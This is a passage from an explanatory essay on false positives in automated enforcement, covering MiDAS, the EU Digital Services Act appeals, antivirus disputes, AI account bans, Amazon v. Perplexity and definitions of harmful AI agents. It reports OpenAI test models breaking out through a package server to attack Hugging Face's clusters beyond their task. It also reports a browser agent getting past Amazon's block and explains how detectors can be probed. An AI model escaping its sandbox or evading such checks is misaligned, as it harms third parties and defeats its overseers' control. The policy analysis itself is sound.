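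MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with records from their employers. One of its methods spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. MiDAS would count $500 in earnings for every week, including the weeks without work, so the honest claim would look false.

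The system then sent a questionnaire, often only to the person's online account with the agency, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had found work and no longer checked the account, and some letters went to old addresses. The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but did not explain the discrepancy behind the question. If the person did not reply, MiDAS ruled that they had committed fraud. Content ID, by contrast, drops a claim when the accuser fails to reply.

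People had 30 days to appeal against the finding, but some did not know that the period had started. They learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

After a federal lawsuit in 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It then reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The findings involving staff were still unreliable, and their lower error rate may partly reflect different kinds of cases.

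The 93% figure means MiDAS had a precision of about 7% among the findings in the first review. The reviews could uncover so many errors because they did not depend on people receiving the notice, understanding it and meeting the deadline.

Correcting the false accusations took much longer than making them. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million, but refunds could not reverse bankruptcies or evictions. Some of those affected sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state argued that they had filed notice of their claims too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from when the state took their money, not from when it issued the notices accusing them. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages because the state had violated their right to a fair procedure. That October, nine years after MiDAS went into use, the state agreed to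 a $20 million settlement.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a legal right to most of what was missing in Michigan, mainly through three articles.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that hosts people's content must normally send a user a statement of reasons when it removes their content or restricts their account. The statement must give the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to object. Platforms must also submit their statements to a public database, which the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* describes as the first of its kind.

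Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and a platform may not decide a complaint solely by automated means. Software can still do much of the review, and a person who approves every recommendation in a few seconds would add little scrutiny.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays even if it wins, but it does not have to follow the decision. Legislators left the decisions non-binding because critics feared that private bodies would otherwise replace the courts.

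The law has led to a great many reversals. European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had challenged through internal complaints. More recent figures come from Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, who added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed the outcome, they had reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, fully or in part. These are some of the results:

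| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

Reversal rates alone do not show that SHEIN's detectors are ten times worse than YouTube's. A marketplace might restore a product after the seller supplies a missing document, which would count as a reversal even if the first decision was correct. A low reversal rate can result from accurate decisions, careless reviews or many hopeless complaints. Maynard also warns that the services define a complaint differently.

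The outside bodies seem to find against platforms much more often, in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in that half-year. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that default decisions raise this figure. The centre, one of the certified bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Platforms lost 88% of cases when defaults are included, and 59% of the cases where the centre could see the content.

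Even the 59% combines two kinds of error. Many users complained that a platform had left something harmful online, and the centre agreed in 63% of the complaints of this kind that it reviewed. The possible false positives are among the removals. The centre reviewed nearly 600 of these and disagreed with the platform in 52%. In one case, Facebook had taken down a Czech photographer's nude picture although he had blurred it as the rules required. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so about three months after he complained.

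Appeals against account suspensions have gone much worse. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. The centre usually asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send only the user's profile text. The user then wins by default, but the decision is not binding, and the centre often does not learn whether the platform has restored the account.

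The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: the exchange of information, which platform decisions qualify for review, how platforms tell users about the option, fees, and whether platforms carry out the dispute settlement bodies' decisions. KPMG found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other duty under the DSA, and named Article 20, which covers internal complaints, as one of the weak points.

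Sullivan and colleagues consider the fees the most neglected problem. In a laboratory experiment in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. But in the version they tested, the decision was binding, and the person complaining paid a substantial fee, which the platform refunded only if the complaint succeeded. The final law allows a small fee, but bodies that compete for users have dropped it. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They work with a partnership of platforms that would benefit from fewer disputes, though the incentive they describe is real. A fee would also deter honest people with little to gain, and would raise the reversal rate, making platforms look worse even if their accuracy hadn't changed.

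Appeal systems can lack even basic features. The European Commission provisionally found that Meta's complaint form did not let Facebook and Instagram users explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, according to *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promise to add a text box and let users attach up to three files binding, and gave it four months to comply. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and says they leave problems such as unjustified account bans unsolved.

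### Antivirus verdicts and AI account bans

A developer whose program is flagged by antivirus software has fewer rights than a Facebook user, because nothing like Article 20 of the Digital Services Act seems to guarantee the developer an answer. Most vendors do accept correction requests, usually through a web form where the developer submits the file and the name of the detection. An analyst or another automated system then re-examines the file, and if the vendor agrees that the detection was wrong, it corrects it in an update. But the developer often learns of the problem from a customer, and the name of a trojan does not explain what in the program resembled one.

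The developer may also have to appeal several times, because VirusTotal can show which products flag a file but cannot change their results. The developer of Thinkgrinder, the harmless package that eight detection engines flagged in AV-Comparatives' test, might have needed to persuade eight companies. If a vendor corrects the error by putting the file's hash on an allowlist, its product may flag the next version, which will have a different hash. If the vendor narrows the faulty signature instead, the correction also protects later versions and other people's programs.

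AI providers can cut off many systems with one decision, because banning an account stops every agent that runs on it. Anthropic (2026) reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Appeals equaled about 3.5% of bans, although some may concern bans from an earlier period, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to nearly 11% within six months. Bans may have become less accurate, reviewers more generous or appeals stronger. A single faulty rule that wrongly banned many people could also explain the rise.

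The 42,000 reversals make up 0.37% of the bans, but that figure includes only known errors, so it isn't the error rate. About 11 million bans were never appealed. If most of those accounts belonged to people who mass-produce fake ones, nearly all of these bans may have been correct. But if 1% were wrong, there would be about 110,000 more errors, well over twice as many as appeals have found. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 unappealed bans would give a rough idea of which case is closer to the truth.

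Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes how account holders can appeal a ban by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. The company's safeguards team can then investigate. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline. Consumers banned for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they need not lose their past work if the ban was wrong. Anthropic also files reports under the Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, so the Act's protections may not extend to everything people do with its models.

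### When an agent is stopped in mid-task

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database overnight, and at two in the morning its model provider bans the account. The agent cannot appeal because the ban cuts off its access to the model it runs on. The owner discovers the problem at nine, with half the records in each database. Even if the provider reverses the ban that afternoon, the migration will still be incomplete.

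When an agent is blocked by someone else's website, it can be unclear who may appeal. The agent's user has lost a purchase but may have no account with the site. The company that runs the agent may see thousands of blocks a day and care about few of them. The site's owner may have bought the filter from a security company that has no relationship with the user or the agent's company. To make an appeal possible, the refusal could include a case number and an address for objections, in a form the agent can pass on to its user. The agent could then draft the appeal, and the person or company it works for could decide whether to send it.

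If appeals could be automated with little effort, reviewers could receive millions of them. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act already lets platforms suspend the handling of complaints from people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. If platforms also relied on automated judgements for those suspensions, some people will have lost the right to appeal because of a false positive.

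The outside bodies are far too slow for an agent, whose task may last only an hour. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. Most of the useful review therefore has to happen before a wrongful block does damage. YouTube's warning during an upload is one model. A provider could similarly let an agent submit its plan and learn which steps would trigger a block before it has moved half the records. This would work for steps the agent can foresee, but agents often change their plans.

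A person can also review some decisions before they take effect. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours over six months, or roughly 75 full-time staff. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans beforehand at the same pace would take about 2,100 staff. But a provider could limit advance review to accounts with a long, clean history or with agents in the middle of a job, where a wrong ban does the most harm. It could stop new tasks on those accounts at once and let a reviewer decide whether the current one may finish.

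For single actions, Claude Code already has something close to an immediate appeal, since repeated refusals bring in the user, but this helps only if the user is there. For unattended work, a system could adapt Content ID's 30-day rule and let a pause lapse unless a reviewer confirms it in time. With a 15-minute limit, a false positive would delay an honest agent by 15 minutes. However, an attacker could set off so many alarms that reviewers could not reach the important one in time. The rule therefore suits minor, reversible actions, while a command to delete a database should stay blocked until someone approves it.

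If the policing system blocks an agent before any appeal, it can still save the agent's place in the task through a reversible quarantine. This makes a later appeal more useful, because the agent can continue where it stopped if the block is lifted. Even then, it may be too late to finish the task, for example if the agent was trying to buy concert tickets that have since sold out.

### Whether notice and reasons help attackers

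Operators often object that explanations teach attackers how to avoid detection. If an antivirus company tells a malware author which line of code it recognised, the author will change that line. Even a notice without an explanation can alert attackers. An intruder who learns that a password was a decoy will leave, and a botnet's operators will move if somebody warns them of a takedown.

Hiding the reason for a detection protects some detectors more than others. An attacker who has a copy of an antivirus product can test files on it privately. If the product relies on one pattern somewhere in a file of 1,024 sections, the attacker can remove half the file, see whether the alarm persists, and repeat with the half that contains the pattern. Ten tests are enough to find the section, so hiding the reason from developers adds little protection. A classifier is harder to work out by testing if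 it combines hundreds of features, or if it runs only on the provider's servers and limits the number of attempts. For these detectors, a detailed explanation could help an attacker a good deal.

Operators can often give useful reasons for a decision without revealing anything secret. MiDAS notices could have identified the employer whose figures contradicted the recipient's, and the weeks in question, without making fraud any easier. An antivirus company can name the behaviour it objected to, such as changing another program's memory, without disclosing the exact pattern it detects. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to give reasons for decisions about deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, so a platform that wrongly classifies an honest seller as a spammer may not tell the seller why.

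In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, the detector flagged 9,999 legitimate sessions and 99 harmful ones. Suppose a detailed explanation saves the owner of each legitimate session $100 of work, about $1 million in total, and each harmful session that gets through costs $1 million. If the explanations help even two of the 99 attackers succeed, they do more harm than good, although 99% of the people who receive them are honest.

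The objection can therefore justify withholding details when a missed attack would do serious harm. It is a much weaker reason for refusing notice, because an attacker whose program has stopped working already knows that something is wrong. Where secrecy matters, as with a decoy, the operator can delay the notice until the investigation is over. The objection doesn't justify refusing a separate review either, because the operator can show the reviewer the full evidence and tell the owner only the outcome. This works only if the reviewer receives the evidence, which Appeals Centre Europe does not in most account suspensions.

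## Who decides what counts as harmful

In many disputes about false positives, both sides agree about what a program did but disagree about whether a policing system should stop programs that do it. An appeal is little use in these disputes, because reviewers usually ask whether the decision followed the operator's rules, not whether the rules are right.

### Potentially unwanted programs

Antivirus companies have had this trouble for more than twenty years with potentially unwanted programs, or PUPs, which are unwelcome but not viruses. Examples include toolbars that redirect a browser's searches, installers that add other companies' programs, and "cleaners" that report hundreds of trivial errors and charge to fix them. The user has usually agreed to the installation, at least by clicking a button.

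Most vendors publish criteria for potentially unwanted programs. Microsoft's criteria cover software that puts advertisements into web pages, installers that offer software from other developers, and programs that behave differently when a security product is present. File-sharing programs count only on organisations' computers, so Defender may flag a program at work but not at home. A program can also qualify because other trusted security companies detect it, so Microsoft may use another vendor's judgement as evidence. The criteria of Malwarebytes, a competitor, include deceptive advertising, difficult removal and mostly negative user ratings.

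Some of these criteria are easy to check. An analyst can run an installer and see whether it adds a second program. There is no similar test for how much advertising is too much, or how many bad reviews are enough to count a program as harmful.

Suppose 70% of people with a certain toolbar would remove it if they understood it, and the other 30% like it. A vendor will be wrong for 30% of them if it removes the toolbar from every computer, and for 70% if it leaves it alone. A better detector would not help, because the vendor already knows what the toolbar does. Asking each user would help if users read the question, but people who approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts may not read this one either.

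### Zango v. Kaspersky

Zango gave people games, music and videos in exchange for watching advertisements as they browsed (law firm MSK, 2009). Kaspersky classified Zango's software as adware and blocked it, and Zango sued. Zango maintained that it installed its software only with the user's consent and made removal easy, according to *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), the ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It also complained that Kaspersky disabled the software without asking, while other antivirus products let users ignore a warning (Sunstein, *Federal Good Samaritan Statute Protects Seller of Software That Blocks Adware*). But in 2006 Zango had paid $3 million to settle US government charges that it installed adware by deception and made it hard to remove.

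Kaspersky relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects companies that give people the technical means to block material that is obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The section lets the company or its users judge what is objectionable. The court held that Kaspersky qualified because its product regularly fetched new malware definitions from a central server. On the users' lack of choice, the judges thought that anyone unhappy with Kaspersky could uninstall it and buy something less strict. This is a fair answer for users who know what their antivirus software has blocked, and why. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a vendor could abuse the protection to block its competitors.

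In terms of the cost rule, immunity lowers the vendor's cost of a false positive. A small antivirus company can then block a rich adware company's product without fearing years of legal bills, which makes its users safer. But an honest developer loses the threat of a lawsuit, the main threat that might have made the vendor more careful. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content* describes the protection after this case as "near limitless". The law professor Goldman (2009) points out in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* that even a victory would have come too late for Zango, which had shut down a few months before the ruling.

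### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

A dispute between Enigma Software and Malwarebytes soon tested Fisher's warning. Both companies sell programs that remove malware, and for years neither flagged the other's products. In 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for potentially unwanted programs and began to quarantine two of Enigma's programs. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. Malwarebytes answered that the programs met its criteria, and that Section 230 left the choice of criteria to the vendor.

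In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the majority held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a vendor objects to for anticompetitive reasons. The law's stated goals include encouraging competition and giving users more control over what they receive, and blocking a company's software because it is a rival serves neither goal. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the law covers whatever the provider considers objectionable and contains no exception for competitors. Because the case was at an early stage, the judges had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, and they did not decide whether Malwarebytes had acted to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

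The ruling makes a vendor's legal protection depend on its motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. Malwarebytes may have both disliked Enigma's sales methods and wanted its customers. Vendors now run a greater legal risk when they flag a competitor's program than when they flag another company's program for the same behaviour. This gives the maker of an unwanted program a reason to add a virus scanner to it and call itself a competitor.

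The dispute then moved to the labels. Malwarebytes had described Enigma's programs as "malicious", as "threats" and as potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), and Enigma called this false advertising. Only a false statement of fact can break the federal law on false advertising, and a district court had ruled that all three labels were opinions. *The fact/opinion divide* (Tushnet, 2023) reports that the appeals court reversed that ruling for "malicious" and "threats" but not for "PUP". The majority wrote that calling a competitor's software malicious and a threat was "more a statement of objective fact than a non-actionable opinion", a sentence Enigma quoted in its press release (Enigma Software Group, 2023). An expert can test whether a program damages a computer or steals from it, but whether the program is unwanted depends on the user.

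Judge Patrick Bumatay disagreed, because he thought that "malicious" and "threat" also depended on each company's judgement and that vendors would hesitate to warn people about software if a court might later contradict them. Goldman, in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, praised the dissent, noted that a visiting judge had cast the deciding vote, and predicted that the district court would dismiss the case again. *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (Tushnet, 2024) reports that in 2024 the district court instead rejected one of Malwarebytes' main arguments. Malwarebytes had argued that because it published its definitions and criteria, a reasonable customer would know that "threat" did not mean malware. Enigma alleged that hundreds of users had complained to it after seeing the labels.

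The 2023 ruling separates two kinds of dispute fairly well. If a vendor calls a program malicious, the developer can offer evidence that the vendor is mistaken, but if the vendor calls it unwanted, the developer can only argue for a different rule. The vendor's software quarantines the program either way, and a vendor that wants to avoid lawsuits can change the label from "malicious" to "unwanted" and keep blocking the program.

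### Amazon v. Perplexity

Here the user wanted the software, but Amazon refused it. The software is Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop on the user's instructions. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of what the browser shows to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to go next, while the user's own browser sends every request to Amazon.

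Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon calling Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick".

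Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and show people more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order eight days later and cancelled it on 4 August.

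The appeals court's decision depended on who "accesses" a website. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot break the law. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's computer but did not contact Amazon's, so Perplexity had not accessed the store either, which left only the user. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Perplexity likened the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that ordinary browsers do not shop, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons.

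Amazon had relied on an older case, in which the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook. The judges replied that the earlier court had assumed Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, because the argument then was about permission. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, thought the ruling was legally and technically correct.

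The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, or whether a developer could ever control an agent so closely that the developer was the one gaining access. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against destructive agents, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost again on 10 September.

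On 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta refused to leave Amazon out of it. The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted the store, that would disprove the fact on which the August ruling rested. For now, US hacking law does not keep Comet out of Amazon, and the claims based on Amazon's terms are undecided.

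Muse may have less protection than Comet. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers would contact Amazon instead of the user's. The user gives the same instruction in both cases and the store receives much the same order, but a court could treat the two agents differently because of where the software runs. That may be a sound reading of an old law, but the software's location is a poor way to decide whether an agent is harmful.

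### Identification and exclusion

Amazon demands that agents identify themselves and that they stay away if it tells them to. The first demand is much easier to defend, because a site that knows which visitors are agents can add checks before expensive purchases and contact the right company when something goes wrong. In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) lists Amazon's concerns about Muse as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse seems to capture and store customers' passwords. That could be true even if Meta keeps them, as it says, in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them.

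Amazon defends its right to exclude agents by comparing them to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A delivery app, though, presents the restaurant to the public as part of its own service. Someone who sends a friend to collect a meal does not normally ask the restaurant's permission. A shopping agent acts for one customer at a time, as the friend does, but a single company runs it for millions of customers, as with a delivery app.

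Amazon also gains from excluding agents. TechSpot puts its 2025 advertising revenue at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the product its user asked for is a poor audience for ads. Suppose, using invented figures, that Amazon earns $3 on a sale and another $4 by showing ads to the person who makes it. If it admits an agent, it earns $3. If it blocks the agent and nine in ten users come back to shop for themselves, it earns an average of $6.30 for each order the agent would have placed. Blocking is more profitable whenever more than about 43% of users come back. Amazon would then profit from a false positive, so it would have a financial reason to block even an agent it knows to be honest. Its security concerns may also be real, but a site with such an interest is not a neutral judge of which agents are dangerous, particularly when it has shopping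 assistants of its own.

The two demands conflict. If sites exclude agents that identify themselves, honest developers will disguise their agents, as Perplexity allegedly did. Sites then have to distinguish attackers from disguised but harmless agents, and they will make ordinary mistakes more often.

Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. If the law enforced every site's terms, people could incur serious liability by visiting a page without checking whether they were allowed to. If it enforced none, site owners could not turn away even hostile visitors. He expects site owners to claim more than they need whenever the law backs them.

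### What each rule-maker knows and gains

Amazon, its customers and the courts are only three of the parties that might write the rule:

| Rule-maker | What it knows | What it gains from a strict rule | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | What the program is for, but often not what it does | A safer computer | Nobody, or an employer's own staff and customers |
| Website | What a visitor does on the site, but not who sent it | Less abuse, and sometimes more advertising revenue or less competition | Its customers and shareholders |
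| Security vendor | How a program behaves on millions of computers, but not whether each user wants it | A reputation for catching threats | Its customers, but hardly ever the developers it blocks |
| AI provider | The conversation and the agent's actions, but not what permission the user has | Less misuse of its models and less trouble with governments | Its customers and governments |
| Industry body | What its members have learned from many cases | Influence, and sometimes fees | Its members |
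| Court | What the parties tell it about one case | Nothing directly | Higher courts and the legislature |
| Regulator | Whatever records it can make companies hand over | Credit for preventing harm | The government, the legislature and the courts |

A machine's owner has the best claim to decide what runs on it. If an employer bans a text editor from its computers, the ban affects no one outside the company. The owner's claim weakens when the harm falls on other people, as when a camera joins a botnet without its owner noticing. It also does not extend to other people's machines, so a laptop's owner can choose to use the Comet browser but cannot decide whether Amazon must serve it.

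Vendors and AI providers see far more cases than any owner does, but neither hears much from the people it wrongly blocks. A provider can lose a customer by refusing to help an investigator, while a vendor that quarantines a volunteer's program usually loses nothing, because the volunteer was never its customer. Section 230 also removes most of the vendor's legal risk unless the vendor and the volunteer compete.

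Industry bodies have had some success. In 2005 and 2006, the Anti-Spyware Coalition brought competing vendors and consumer groups together to agree on definitions of spyware and related software, which gave developers one set of definitions to read instead of many. AppEsteem, which Dennis Batchelder led after leaving Microsoft, certifies programs against published requirements and keeps a public list of deceptive ones. Software makers pay for certification, and a body that depends on those fees has a reason to be lenient with them. Bodies run by antivirus companies have a similar incentive to go easy on those companies.

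Courts have the least to gain and hear both sides, except in cases like No-IP's, where the judge heard only Microsoft. But they are slow. Enigma first sued in 2016, and the parties were still arguing about the meaning of "threat" in 2024. A court also answers the legal question before it, which may be very different from the one people want answered. The Ninth Circuit wrote at length about the word "access" and had no reason to say whether shopping agents benefit anyone.

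A regulator can write a general rule and demand internal records, so it can find problems that no individual would sue over. The regulator's 2006 settlement with Zango did more to address consent to adware than Zango's own lawsuit did. A regulator also tends to get more blame for a disaster it failed to prevent than for useful software that never appeared, which pushes it towards stricter rules.

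### Making platforms state their rules

The Digital Services Act leaves most of the rule-writing to platforms but requires them to publish the rules. Under Article 14, an online service must state in its terms any restrictions on the content users provide, and describe its policies, procedures and tools for moderation, including automated decisions and human review. These terms must be clear, public and machine-readable, and the service must tell users about significant changes. It must also enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

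Publishing a rule lets people see whether a decision misapplied it or correctly applied a rule they dislike. If the rule is machine-readable, an agent could also check it before starting work and avoid a site that would block it halfway through a task. A platform's duty to be objective might restrain it from enforcing a rule only against its rivals.

Article 14 has much less effect on the content of the rules. Amazon already told Muse users that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use, but this didn't resolve the dispute, because Meta and its users knew the rule and rejected it. The article also concerns restrictions on information that users provide, so it applies much more clearly to a seller's deleted listing than to a refused shopping agent. It generally does not cover antivirus software on someone's own computer.

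### Four meanings of "harmful AI"

Proposals for AI that would police other AI often leave "harmful" undefined. A harmful action could mean one that the agent's operator has forbidden, one that its target does not want, one that has dangerous effects, or one that breaks the law. The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for comparing these four definitions.

OpenAI had authorised hacking, but only of the software in the test. It had also denied the models direct internet access, which implies that they were to stay off the internet. Some of them recognised that the attack was probably outside their task. If implied limits count, the models did something forbidden as soon as they broke out through the package server, before any outsider was affected, so a monitor using this definition could have acted earliest. If only written prohibitions count, whether the models did something forbidden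 depends on how thorough the instructions were. Defining harm as doing something forbidden is also useless against criminals, whose agents do exactly what their operators want, and it classes as harmful an agent that does no damage but reads a file after the hour its policy allows.

An agent can be defined as harmful if its target does not want it there. The agents on Hugging Face's clusters plainly meet this definition. A defender can apply it without knowing where an attack comes from or, in this case, what instructions OpenAI gave. It also accounts for consent, since the same actions would have been harmless if Hugging Face had hired somebody to test its security. But Amazon does not want Comet either, and companies do not want journalists' programs that collect evidence against them. Because the definition puts an unwanted shopping agent in the same category as an intruder, it gives defenders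 little guidance on how to respond.

Harmfulness can be defined by how much damage an agent could do. Agents with administrator-level access to several clusters can do enormous damage, whatever their purpose, while an agent that buys a phone charger cannot. This definition also covers accidents, such as coding agents exposing passwords without any bad intent. However, it requires the policing system to predict the damage. The OpenAI models were looking for answers to a test, and if they had found them in a public file, nobody would have been hurt. People also disagree about which effects count as harm. Amazon could argue that agents harm it financially by skipping its advertisements, but many of its customers would call that a benefit.

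The law gives the least clear answer of the four. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an AI model is a tool and cannot itself commit the federal offence. A court might well attribute the access to OpenAI, since there was no user between it and Hugging Face, but the offence also requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face could still try a claim that doesn't require intent, such as negligence. It would be strange to call the models harmless on these grounds, given that Amazon argued for nine months that even shopping was hacking. Laws also differ between countries, and a policing system cannot wait for a court to rule.

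| Meaning of "harmful" | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Comet on Amazon | A criminal's own hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by its operator | Yes, if implied limits count | No | No |
| Unwanted by its target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous in effect | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Outside the law | Unclear | Not under hacking law so far; contract claims undecided | Yes |

Judging by danger gives the most sensible results in these cases, but danger is also the hardest of the four for a machine to assess in advance. The other three are better used to decide who may stop the agent. An operator may stop its own agent for breaking any instruction, however trivial. A target may turn away an agent it does not want on its own systems, subject to laws on competition and consumer rights. Neither reason would justify disabling the agent on a third party's computer. That should require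 both serious danger and legal authority, such as the police and courts had when they removed Emotet.

### One definition or several

Developers would benefit most from a shared definition. Suppose ten vendors each reject 5% of legitimate agents because of unrelated peculiarities in their rules. Only about 60% of legitimate agents would satisfy all ten, compared with 95% under one shared rule of the same strictness. A shared definition would also make published false positive rates comparable and let operators act on each other's warnings. At present, an insurer that hears a hospital's agent is "malicious" cannot know whether the agent stole records or only asked for one it was not supposed to see. A shared definition would also make it harder for a company to adopt one that classifies a competitor's agents as harmful.

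One argument against a common rule is that a hospital and a games website should not have the same threshold, because their mistakes do different amounts of damage. They also need different software, and a program that is unwanted on one computer can be the reason someone bought another. A mistake in a common rule would affect everyone at once, as a mistake in a shared antivirus engine does, and users could not follow the Ninth Circuit's advice to Zango's users to buy a less strict product. Large companies can send people to every meeting where the rule is written, while a volunteer who maintains scientific software cannot. Governments that suspect each other of building dangerous AI are unlikely to agree on more than a short list of harms.

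There is less to disagree about if vendors and sites share descriptions of what software does instead of verdicts on whether it is harmful. A common vocabulary could include "reads stored passwords", "does not identify itself", "installs other software" and "copies itself to other computers". Anyone with the evidence can check such a statement, so a developer could contest a false one. Each owner, site or vendor would then decide which of these behaviors to block and be responsible for that choice. The 2023 Enigma ruling already gives vendors some reason to do this, since they can be sued over a label that makes a false factual claim.

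A short common list of prohibited acts would still be useful for the few cases where people want to stop an agent everywhere, such as when it breaks into computers and copies itself onto them without permission. Even that ban would cover Welchia and any program sent to hunt down a rogue AI. The list would therefore need an exception for programs with legal authority, and governments would argue about whose authority counts.

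Shared descriptions can also turn back into a single rule without anyone deciding that they should. Most site owners will keep a product's default setting rather than read a list of twenty behaviours and choose among them. If one company supplies that product to a fifth of all websites, whoever picks the default in practice decides what those sites treat as harmful.
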